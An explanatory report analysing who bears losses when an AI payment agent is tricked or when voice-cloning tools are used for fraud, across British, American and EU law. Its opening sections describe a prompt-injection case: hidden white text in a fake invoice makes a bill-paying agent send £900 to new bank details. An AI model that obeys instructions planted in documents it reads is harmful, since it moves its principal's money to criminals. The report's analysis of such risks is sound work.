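RUSI gives a hypothetical example in its commentary of 2 December 2026. A very small business lets an AI agent pay its everyday bills under £1,000. A criminal emails a false invoice with hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money there. The owner never clicks a malicious link or approves the payment. Nobody appears to have counted real losses of this kind.

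Suppose Owen's bakery receives a £900 invoice that seems to come from its flour supplier. The criminal could write the instruction in white text on a white background. Owen would see an ordinary invoice, but the software would read all the text in the file. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works because a language model receives its user's instructions and the contents of the invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell commands from information.

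### Whether Owen consented

A British bank must promptly refund a payment to which the payer did not consent. But Owen can consent in advance, without approving each invoice, so the bank can argue that he consented when he gave the agent power to pay. RUSI points out, however, that permission to settle an invoice may not cover a payment the agent made because of malicious instructions.

Much depends on what Owen told the agent. If he let it pay only known suppliers, using bank details he had already checked, this payment fell outside his permission. If he told it to pay whatever invoices arrived, the bank's argument is much stronger, because he left the choice of recipient to the agent. Many owners will probably have written something in between, such as "pay the routine bills".

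Even if Owen gave the agent only a narrow permission, he may not get a refund, because the bank never saw that permission. It received a payment order with the correct login details, and it could argue that Owen had made the agent appear to have full authority. It could also argue that he was grossly negligent in sharing his login, in which case he could lose the refund even if the payment was unauthorised.

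### Whether the criminal deceived a "consumer"

If Owen did consent, he can try to claim under Britain's compulsory refund rule, which covers businesses as small as his. It would give him at least £800 after the excess. But the rule applies only if the fraudster's dishonesty served to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying. The bank can argue that the fraudster manipulated software and that Owen knew nothing about the payment.

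The refund rule leaves unclear whether tricking an AI agent counts as deceiving the consumer, but the better view is that the fraudster deceived Owen's business. If the bakery is a limited company, the "consumer" under the rule is the company, and a criminal can deceive a company only through whoever handles its payments. The rule would clearly apply if a bookkeeper had fallen for a false invoice. Parliament has already dealt with a similar problem in criminal law. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can commit fraud by making a false statement to a machine.

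The bank's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. It answers Owen's first claim by treating the agent's payment as his own act, but answers the second by denying that deceiving the agent amounts to deceiving him. RUSI warns that such a payment could be too "authorised" for one protection and not "sufficiently human-led" for the other. A court could avoid this by treating the agent's actions as Owen's for both purposes, which would give him a refund. But the two protections are worded differently, so a court might not read them together.

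Owen would have a much simpler claim if the agent had prepared the payment and he had tapped "approve", because the false invoice would then have deceived a person. He might also have seen his bank's warning that the supplier's name did not match the account. When the agent pays by itself, that warning may reach only the software.

### The same payment in the United States

An American bakery would probably bear the loss. The agent used access that the owner had given it, so Article 4A would normally treat the payment order as the bakery's own.

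A consumer has a better chance. Suppose Helen lets an agent pay her household bills, and hidden text in a plumber's invoice makes it transfer $900 to a criminal. The difficulty is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act's exception for transfers by someone to whom she "furnished" her means of access. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, acknowledges that this exception could leave customers liable for their agents' mistakes. A court could view Helen's payment in at least three ways.

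| Who made the payment | Helen's loss if she reports it promptly |
|---|---|
| Helen, using the agent as a tool | $900 |
| The company that runs the agent, to which she gave her login | $900 |
| The criminal, using the agent as a tool | At most $50 |

The third view describes the fraud best, because the criminal chose where the money went and had no authority from Helen, but it is harder to fit to the law. Regulation E's commentary protects customers when a thief obtains their means of access through fraud, but this criminal never had Helen's login and only influenced software that did. The second view fits the exception more closely. The reason for the exception also supports that view, because the bank cannot know what Helen allowed the agent to do. Even so, lawmakers in 1978 were thinking of people, and a court would have to decide whether giving a password to software means furnishing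 it to a "person".

The credit card rules raise the same problem. The $50 cap does not apply if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and the Consumer Bankers Association considers it unclear at best whether an agent has that authority. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the payment, as it does under the 1978 Act. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over these questions.

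### New terms at American banks

Several banks have tried to settle the matter by contract. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026, and its summary of them, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), states that requests sent through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".

According to Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, the bank's clause on AI agents treats their transactions as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification", and warns customers in capitals that they use agents "AT YOUR OWN RISK". The bank disclaims any duty to review what agents do, even when someone has manipulated the information they act on. A customer who withdraws an agent's access must keep evidence of the withdrawal and remains responsible until the bank has been told.

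The May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) already had a similar rule for human delegates. Under it, customers are responsible for all of a delegate's actions on their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". The comparison is imperfect because hidden text that works on one customer's AI agent will probably work on every customer's copy of it, while a false invoice that fools one bookkeeper may not fool the next.

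The new clause cannot remove Helen's rights under the 1978 Act, and it applies only "subject to applicable law or regulation". If a court decided that the criminal made her payment, Wells Fargo would have to refund her despite the clause. If the court decided that the agent's company made the payment, she would not have got a refund under the old terms either. The clause matters more to businesses, which have fewer rights that a contract cannot take away. Faisal quotes the bank's statement that the consumer liability rules "do not apply to business accounts".

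The Korean journalist 송 (2026) reported in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* that Citibank's November terms make customers responsible even if someone hacks their agent.

Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, warned customers in October to understand the risks of a "liability transfer". He meant that customers who let an outside agent into their accounts take responsibility for that decision, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限 戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026). Banks want customers to take that responsibility, but it is still undecided whether the law lets banks transfer the loss from a hijacked agent to a consumer.

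### Keeping agents out of accounts

Banks are also trying to stop outside agents from logging in. JPMorgan blocks those it catches using customers' passwords, according to Hong's *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking them too, and that Bank of America and Citi restrict them. PNC has restricted payments by agents it has not authorised, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026).

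These blocks will miss some agents. One bank executive told Mills that it is a struggle to tell agents apart or to know whether the customer authorised them. Many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an agent's actions in the account.

Most banks are moving towards read-only access, which lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. The broker Charles Schwab plans a controlled connection of this kind. Read-only access would have prevented the bakery's loss, because Owen would have had to send the £900 himself. But an agent that cannot pay also saves him less work.

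Security may not be the banks' only motive for keeping agents from moving money, because doing so also protects their cheap deposits. 中财网 reports a warning from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that agents could keep moving customers' money out of current accounts paying about 0.1% into accounts paying more than 3%. Wells Fargo's chief executive called such fears completely exaggerated.

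### When an agent pays by card

Paying by card avoids some of these questions. If Helen's agent buys $200 shoes from a fake shop and nothing arrives, she can probably dispute the charge just as if she had chosen the shop herself.

This protection does not cover every mistake. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of an agent that orders 500 apples instead of five. If an honest grocer delivers all 500, Helen cannot complain of fraud or non-delivery and depends on the grocer's returns policy. Hidden instructions could also make the agent buy real gift cards and send them to the criminal. The shop would have delivered what the agent ordered, so Helen would have to argue that the purchase was unauthorised. The card networks promise that cardholders will not pay for unauthorised purchases, but whether this one qualifies depends on what authority she gave the agent.

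Visa and Mastercard both launched tools for agent purchases in autumn 2025. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association still considered it unsettled who pays when a criminal takes over an agent. The association suggested that the industry write private rules to bind AI developers, merchants, marketplaces and banks, much as card network rules bind banks and merchants now.

The association also worries that agents will choose cheaper ways to pay, such as stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value against a currency. These payment methods may not allow chargebacks. An agent told to find the lowest price could save Helen $3 on a $200 purchase but give up her right to dispute it.

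### When a chatbot recommends a fake shop

The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. The retailer Next bought the brand, and the Russell & Bromley website closed. Criminals then built copies of the site to lure people who still wanted to shop there. By June, Ask Silver, a service that checks possible scams, had found some of these copies in ChatGPT's answers to shoppers. One such request was for "popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags", according to Futurism. National Trading Standards, a consumer protection body for England and Wales, listed four of the copies.

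*AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper against it. These figures do not measure a shopper's chance of being robbed, because Podqi also counted shops that sell knockoffs, and some of its questions, such as those about a brand's regional websites, were especially likely to bring up bad results.

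When a chatbot only recommends a fake site, the shopper looks at the site and pays for the shoes herself, so the legal problem in Owen's case does not arise. The table compares her position with that of someone whose agent pays.

| What happened | British bank transfer | American bank transfer | Card payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text made an agent pay a criminal | Refund disputed | Unclear for consumers, unlikely for businesses | Refund if the goods never arrive, otherwise unclear |
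| An agent misread an honest invoice and paid too much | No fraud refund | Probably no refund | Usually depends on the merchant |
| A chatbot recommended a fake shop and the customer paid | Normally refunded | Normally no refund | Refund if the goods never arrive |

In Britain, someone who falls for the copycat site therefore has a clearer right to a refund than someone whose agent falls for it. That is hard to justify, since the first person at least had a chance to notice that something was wrong. If no fraud is involved and an agent overpays a real supplier by mistake, the customer can ask for the excess back, and the supplier has no right to keep it.

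### What the agent's supplier owes its customer

In a voice-cloning scam, the victim has usually never dealt with the company whose software copied the voice and may never identify it. Owen, by contrast, chose his agent and probably pays a subscription for it, so he can claim that a service he bought performed badly. Contract law compensates lost money more readily than negligence law does. The company that offers the agent, the deployer, may also have records of the invoice, the hidden text and the payment.

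The deployer can also prevent this fraud fairly easily by making the agent hold any payment to new bank details until the customer confirms them. Owen could set up this rule himself, but the deployer could do it once for all its customers, and it knows much more about hidden instructions than a baker does.

An AI company's contract can limit how much a customer recovers from it. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months. Under such a term, a customer who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $900 loss. Other companies' terms vary, and businesses may be able to negotiate contracts for the agents they buy, but a small business such as a bakery has little power to do so.

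Attendees at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium on agent payments doubted that consumers could win much protection through contracts. They pointed out that most online tools come with arbitration clauses that restrict class actions. Without a class action, few people would pay a lawyer to recover $900.

Owen's claim is somewhat stronger in Britain, where a court can strike out an unreasonable term that excludes liability for carelessness. He would still have to show that the deployer was careless, and the deployer could reply that nobody can block every prompt injection attack. His better argument is that the deployer should have expected some attacks to succeed and made the agent ask for approval before paying a new account.

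British law already covers licensed firms that start payments from customers' bank accounts. The bank refunds an unauthorised payment first and can then recover the money from the firm if the firm was responsible. If Owen's deployer held such a licence, its terms with him would not protect it from the bank's claim. But these rules would help Owen only if he had not consented to the payment.

The fraud-prevention company Darwinium asked 500 fraud, risk and security leaders who should be responsible when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Of these, 39% chose the AI provider, 20% the customer, 14% the merchant and 11% the bank, according to *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Darwinium's chief executive (Faulkner, 2026). PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, also wants AI developers to bear responsibility for such losses, The Korea Daily reports. He has an obvious interest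 in saying so, but banks like his can do more than Owen can to make developers responsible. AI companies need access to banks' systems for their agents to make payments, and banks could grant it only to companies that agree to reimburse customers when someone hijacks the agent.

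## What voice-cloning companies and model developers owe to fraud victims

Unlike Owen the baker, Helen has no contract with the company whose software was used to deceive her, so she would have to sue it in tort, the law of wrongs that applies even between people who have never dealt with each other. Her odds under American tort law are poor. No fraud victim appears to have won money from a voice-cloning company or publicly settled with one, and there seems to be no published case of a victim suing one.

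Suppose Helen does try, to get back the $9,000 she sent from Albany.

### Finding out whose software it was

The best-known successful trace of a cloned voice began in January 2024, when New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Pindrop, a company that detects fake audio, cleaned up a recording and shared it with Bloomberg News. ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, offers a classifier that estimates whether its own software made a clip. The classifier rated the recording an 84% match, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, also used the classifier and concluded that the clip probably came from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs banned the account that made the clip.

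Helen probably has no recording. Even if she does, a classifier built to recognise one company's output can't identify which of the other companies made the voice.

Even after a criminal investigation, a victim may not learn which AI tools were used. In November 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men of using AI to pose as executives and lawyers and of taking more than $129 million (Li, *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, 2026). The Justice Department's announcement does not name the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026).

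Courts have occasionally let people collect damages without identifying which manufacturer's product harmed them. In 1989 New York's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy collect from its makers in proportion to their market shares. But every company's DES was equally dangerous, while voice-cloning services have different safeguards. A court is therefore unlikely to make a service with strong safeguards pay for a fraudulent clip that another service might have made.

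The search could also cost more than $9,000. A company that lost millions, as Arup did, would have more reason to pay for it. So would an insurer that had reimbursed such a company and taken over its claim, although it would normally acquire only the rights the company had.

### Whether the company owed Helen any care

Suppose Helen learns that the criminal cloned the voice with a hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers and is open to anyone with an account. To win a negligence claim against the provider, she must show that it owed her a duty of care. That is hard because courts are reluctant to make a business protect strangers from criminals.

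Two older cases show the difficulty. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with illegally obtained handguns argued that the manufacturers should have distributed their guns more carefully. New York's highest court held that the manufacturers owed them no such duty, partly because so many people could have sued and the manufacturers were remote from the killers. In *Huggins v. Citibank* (2003), a South Carolina man sued banks that had issued credit cards in his name to an impostor. The state's supreme court found his relationship with the banks too distant to create a duty. Helen's complaint closely resembles his because she too blames a business for carelessly equipping an impostor.

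Helen can argue that her case differs from the gun case because a hosted service deals directly with the criminal, while a gun usually passes through a distributor and a shop first. The service receives the voice sample and the script, and it can refuse to produce the audio. The New York court wrote in *Hamilton* that a duty may exist when a defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer puts it in the best position to prevent the harm. That describes a hosted service fairly well, but no court seems to have applied the idea to one.

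### The criminal's part in the loss

The service will also argue that the criminal caused Helen's loss. American courts generally reject this defence if the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the front door of an apartment building broken for months cannot avoid liability by blaming the burglar who walked through it.

Family emergency scams are easy to foresee, since companies, regulators and newspapers have warned for years about scammers who clone a relative's voice. But a voice-cloning service may not have foreseen that a particular customer would commit one, and courts differ on how specific the warning signs must be.

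A better defence is that the loss would have happened even if the service had been careful. Helen must show that a proper safeguard would probably have prevented it. If the service had demanded proof of her son's consent, the criminal might have used a competitor or downloaded a free model, and called her an hour later. If a jury thinks that more likely than not, Helen loses her case even though the service was careless.

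### Stolen money without an injury

Helen's hardest problem is probably that she lost money without suffering any injury or property damage. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and negligence law often does not compensate it. In 2001 New York's highest court rejected a claim by a Madison Avenue delicatessen that had to close for five weeks after part of a nearby office tower collapsed. The deli had lost income, but the collapse had not damaged its property. The court feared that a different rule would let an almost unlimited number of businesses sue over one accident.

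That reasoning is less convincing in Helen's case. A scam call has one intended victim and a definite loss, and none of her neighbors can claim part of it. Even so, she would be asking a court to make an exception.

Product liability law can let a stranger sue the maker of a defective product without proving carelessness, but it too generally requires an injury or damaged property. Helen would also have to persuade the court that an online voice service is a product.

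Helen has a better chance if the service knew what its customer was doing. Fraud law does compensate lost money, and in New York it extends to anyone who substantially helps a fraudster with actual knowledge of the fraud. Suppose a bank emails the service on Monday that a named account is cloning voices for bail scams. If the service takes no action and the account holder calls Helen on Friday, she would have a serious claim against the service.

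A company is unlikely to be liable for aiding fraud just because it knows that some of its customers are criminals. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for helping terrorists who had used their ordinary services. The case concerned an anti-terrorism statute, but the court drew on general principles about aiding wrongdoers. A company that never checks what its customers do may therefore be safer from this kind of claim than one that checks but reacts slowly, as is also the case for online platforms under the EU's rules.

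### Whether Section 230 covers a generated voice

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This protection does not cover content the service helped create or develop.

Both the criminal and the voice-cloning company contributed to Helen's call. The criminal typed "I need $9,000 for a lawyer tonight" and uploaded a clip of her son, and the company's software produced the sentence in his voice. Helen can argue that the voice is what deceived her, because she would have hung up on a stranger saying the same words. That argument is stronger than the company's defense that the lie came entirely from its customer.

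The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. People who lost money in a Chinese penny-stock scheme sued Meta over Facebook advertisements that had promoted it. In March 2026 the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because the company's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the advertisements' wording. The defence succeeded in a companion case about the same kind of scheme, because those plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms spread the advertisements. The *Bouck* investors still recovered nothing from Meta. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the court later dismissed their case too, ruling that federal securities law pre-empted the claims.

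Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, point out that the court issued the March ruling at a stage when it had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true. They still think the ruling could make it easier to sue technology companies that give advertisers generative tools. Courts have become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in generative AI cases, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe Not the Posts* (2026) explains that when a service takes in a user's material and publishes a transformed version, it is harder to distinguish publishing from creating.

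The law could still protect services that took precautions. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable when it had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately got around them. That limit on liability is sensible, but Section 230 does not mention safeguards, so a court could apply the limit more naturally when deciding whether the company was careless.

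In August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence to liability and does not give companies immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* that this removes the law's main benefit, which was ending bad cases before they became expensive. A small voice-cloning company could settle a case it expected to win because of the cost of a long fight in court. The ruling does not bind courts in New York.

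### Why the chatbot lawsuits do not settle this

Many people have sued chatbot companies for harm to their own users. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Another user, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In January 2026 the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves.

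These plaintiffs do not face Helen's main problems. They or their children used the product, so they know which company to sue and had a relationship with it. They complain of physical harm, and no criminal came between the chatbot and the injury. Courts could rule for all of them without deciding whether an AI company owes anything to a stranger who lost money. The settlements set no precedent.

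Lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University come closer. The plaintiffs, who include the widow of a man who died, say ChatGPT encouraged the gunman or helped him plan. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the First Amendment, which the widow argues cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the plaintiffs win on duty and on the gunman's role, Helen could cite the decision on both points, but she would still have to explain why a court should apply a ruling about a death to a bank transfer.

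### What the tests of voice-cloning services found

If a court did accept that the service owed Helen a duty, it would have to decide whether the service's safeguards were good enough. The American non-profit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (March 2025) and found that four lacked basic steps to stop people from cloning a voice without permission.

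| Company | What it required before cloning a voice |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box stating that the speaker had agreed |
| Resemble AI | A recording made in real time, which testers defeated by playing a clip from a computer |
| Descript | A recording of the speaker reading a specific statement of consent |

NBC Miami described the checks at the first five companies. Descript's check was the best of the six, because a criminal is unlikely to find a clip of Helen's son reading that exact statement. The criminal could still make one with another company's cloning software.

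Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated the test, so its results may be out of date for some of these companies. The closest thing to a retest covers only Speechify. UCLA law students tried the product for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the federation addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission in July. Speechify showed them a script to read aloud but accepted a pre-recorded clip with entirely different words. It also required them to tick a box and enter a name, but it accepted any name.

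The students then gave Speechify scripts from known scams. In one, a frightened grandchild asks for $5,000 in bail and begs her grandmother not to tell the family. The software read it out in what the complaint calls a "breathless, panicked voice". It also produced the New Hampshire message in a clone of Biden's voice.

According to the complaint, Speechify's cheapest cloning plan is $19 a month, billed annually, so a criminal would pay $228. One successful $5,000 call would bring in almost 22 times that. The complaint is one side's argument, and it does not show that anyone used Speechify to commit fraud. But Speechify or a regulator could easily repeat the tests it describes.

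This evidence would help Helen prove that Speechify was careless if its tool had cloned her son's voice. The scripts show that the risk was obvious, and Descript's check shows that a competitor was using a better safeguard by early 2025.

### The New Hampshire robocall

Regulators have already punished people over a cloned voice, and regulators do not have to prove that they lost money themselves. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, arranged calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice that urged Democrats not to vote in New Hampshire's January 2024 primary. He paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

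| Who | What they did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Kramer | Arranged the calls and the false number | $6 million federal fine, and an acquittal on state criminal charges in 2025 |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried the calls and vouched for the false number | $1 million settlement and stricter checks on customers |
| ElevenLabs | Supplied the software that cloned the voice | No known penalty |

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, imposed the fine and reached the settlement. It could pursue Kramer because federal law prohibits displaying a false number to cause harm, and Lingo because phone companies must verify the numbers they vouch for. ElevenLabs had no comparable duty to check whether Biden had agreed to the recording, and the FCC does not regulate software companies that only generate audio.

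Weeks after the calls, the FCC declared that an AI-generated voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the robocall law, so callers generally need the recipient's prior consent. People who receive illegal calls can sue for at least $500 per call. That law is aimed at callers, so it would not give Helen a claim against the company that generated the voice.

### The Federal Trade Commission's change of course

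The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, came close to writing a rule for companies like ElevenLabs. In early 2024 it prohibited the impersonation of businesses and government agencies and proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals. The proposal would also have made a company liable for supplying goods or services that it knew, or had reason to know, a customer would use for illegal impersonation. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, cited the rise of voice cloning in the announcement.

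This could have led to money for victims. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that the FTC could not use its usual route to the federal courts to obtain refunds for consumers, but the commission can still seek refunds and civil penalties from a company that breaks one of its rules.

The venture capital firm a16z and several trade associations objected to the words "reason to know" (Federal Register, 2024). They feared that companies would have to police their customers and would stop developing useful tools that a fraudster might misuse. In December 2024, while Khan was still chair, the FTC decided not to proceed with this part of the proposal "at this time".

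A year later the commission also abandoned its best-known case against the maker of a generative tool. Rytr sold an AI writing service that could produce customer reviews, and some subscribers generated hundreds or thousands of them. In 2024 the FTC banned the company from offering such a service. MLex's *US FTC sets aside Rytr order, says it unduly burdens AI innovation* (2025) reported that the agency cancelled the ban in December 2025.

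According to the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, a supplier can break the law through a customer's deception if it provides the deceptive material itself, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that the customer will deceive people. The commission found that its complaint against Rytr fitted none of these situations. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew anyone had published a false review, and the service had honest uses. The order quotes Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, who warned in 2024 that the complaint's theory would also condemn the makers of "pencils, paper, printers".

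The comparison with pencils fits a voice-cloning service less well than a general writing tool, because a hosted service processes every script its customers submit, while a pencil manufacturer never handles their letters. But voice cloning has honest uses, such as narrating audiobooks and restoring speech to people who have lost it. A service would therefore be most at risk of liability if it ignored reports about a particular customer, much as it would be under fraud law.

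In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether its impersonation rule should cover online platforms whose advertising systems help impersonation scams reach consumers, according to *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule to Crack Down on Platform Facilitation* (McDermott, 2026).

### State laws protect the person whose voice it was

Tennessee has one of the few laws aimed at cloning tools. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, makes a company liable for offering software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission. Most voice-cloning companies would reply that their software mainly serves people who do have permission. Speechify would find that harder to argue, since the Consumer Federation of America quotes the company's marketing promise that users can "clone anyone's voice in seconds".

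The bigger limitation for fraud victims is that the Act protects the person whose voice was copied. If Helen and her son lived in Tennessee, he would have the claim, not her. He could ask a court to stop the company from using his voice, and could claim his own losses and the company's profits from that use. But the $9,000 is his mother's loss, and the company's profit from a single clip might be a few dollars.

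Suits against voice-cloning companies have followed the same pattern. Two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in 2024 over clones of their voices (Pappas, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*, 2024). Two voice actors brought a similar case against Lovo. In July 2025 a New York judge dismissed several of their federal claims but allowed state-law claims to continue (Skadden, *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, 2025).

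More states are passing laws on AI impersonation, some with criminal penalties, according to *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 post from the law firm Wiley. The complaint against Speechify cites digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington. Those laws mainly target people who make or share a fake to deceive, so they are easier to use against the caller than against the software company.

State attorneys general can also enforce ordinary consumer protection laws. The complaint argues that Speechify deceives its own users by presenting ineffective checks as real safeguards. That argument could support an order to improve the checks, but it fits Helen's loss less well because she never used Speechify or relied on its safety claims.

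### What the European Union's rules leave out

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. Victims must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but not that the company was careless. The company's liability is not reduced if a third party, such as a criminal, also contributed to the harm.

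However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. Under its introductory recitals, pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. If Helen lived in Vienna and developed depression after the scam, she might be able to claim for her treatment. She could not claim the stolen €9,000, because she lost it through the fraud, not the illness.

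The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025 after governments failed to agree. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a harmful output. Voice cloning is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses, so the disclosure rule would probably not have helped Helen find the right company. The proposal also left each country to decide which losses to compensate.

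Her claim would therefore depend on national law. French courts can award compensation for purely financial losses, but German negligence law generally does not allow it unless the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim.

The EU's AI Act could conceivably be such a law. It requires companies that offer audio-generating systems to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. This duty took effect in August 2026, with extra time for systems already on the market. The Act's recitals list fraud and impersonation among the risks that marking should reduce. A German victim could argue that the duty exists partly to protect her, but no court appears to have ruled on this. She would also have to show that a mark would have prevented her loss, which is difficult if her phone could not detect it.

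The Act also requires professional users to disclose deepfakes, but scammers will not comply. Fines for breaking either duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the lower figure applies, so a voice start-up with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €300,000. The money would go to the authorities, not to victims.

In *AI Generated Deepfake Financial Scams*, Lui and Miglionico argue that current consumer protection rules lack a liability regime for deepfakes and do not explicitly target the developers of generative AI. They propose that developers, online platforms and other parties in the chain share liability, and that developers obtain a licence before releasing their software. The gap they describe exists at least in Europe, where the rule on defective software excludes stolen money and the rule on deepfakes provides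 no compensation.

A Munich court held in 2026 that Google was directly responsible for false statements in its AI-generated search summaries, because they were Google's own content (Techdirt's *liability*). By the same reasoning, a voice-cloning company might be unable to claim the legal protection that the EU gives to companies that only store their users' material. But the order was temporary, and the case concerned publishers whom the summaries had wrongly linked to scams.

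### Hosted services, chatbots and open-weight models

Helen's prospects depend heavily on what kind of company supplied the AI.

| | Hosted voice service | General chatbot company | Publisher of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely contribution to the scam | The cloned voice | Scripts and messages | Files that the criminal runs himself |
| Records of the criminal's use | Account, payment, voice sample and script | Account and conversations | Usually none |
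| Can it cut him off? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Victim's best argument | It ignored a warning or made no real check of consent | It ignored a warning | It released the model without reasonable precautions |

A hosted voice service is the most exposed to liability of the three, because it produces the cloned voice itself and can ask for proof of consent first. Its records could also link a particular customer to Helen's call, if she can identify the service in time and a court orders it to keep them.

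A general chatbot company will usually be harder to hold liable than a voice-cloning company. A criminal might ask a chatbot to write a message from a son who needs a lawyer, but a novelist could ask for the same thing. The criminal could also write the message himself in five minutes, so a victim would struggle to show that the chatbot made any difference. The victim would have a better case if the chatbot had conducted the whole scam, for example by exchanging messages with hundreds of targets and adapting to their replies. The company might then see a pattern that no single message reveals. OpenAI has published reports on scam operations that it found and banned, which suggests that it can detect at least some of them. If a company found such an operation and let it continue, victims could use the company's knowledge as evidence against it.

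Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them without the developer's supervision. The developer normally does not know who uses the model and cannot switch off a copy. Section 230 would matter less here because Helen's claim would concern the developer's own software, not anything a user posted. But she would find it very hard to prove which model made the voice, and the developer would have had no warning about the caller.

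Safeguards in such a model are also easy to remove. Resemble AI, one of the companies in the Consumer Reports test, publishes a free voice-cloning model called Chatterbox. Its software adds an inaudible watermark to the audio, but a user who runs it on their own computer can delete that step. A court might still find it careless to publish a cloning model with no precautions, but Helen would have to show that a precaution would have stopped a criminal who was able to remove it.

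The EU treats some of these publishers more leniently, because its Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The AI Act's marking duty still applies to open-source systems. Neither that exclusion nor anonymity protects a company that downloads an open-weight model and sells cloning to the public. Such a company has customers and records and can refuse jobs, so Helen would do better to sue it than the model's publisher.

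## Whether making developers pay would reduce fraud

Helen would probably lose a lawsuit against a voice-cloning company today, but a legislature could change the law to make the company repay her. That might also reduce scam calls, depending on what the company did to avoid paying and how criminals responded.

### How much a company will spend

A company that only wants to make money keeps spending on precautions until another dollar would save it no more than a dollar. If it bears a share *s* of fraud losses, each dollar of fraud it prevents saves it *s* dollars.

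Suppose, with invented figures, that a voice-cloning company could check its customers' identities for $1 million a year, and that this would prevent $4 million of fraud. The checks are worthwhile overall, but the company will make them only if *s*, the share of fraud losses it has to pay, is at least 25%. At 20%, it would spend $1 million to save itself $800,000.

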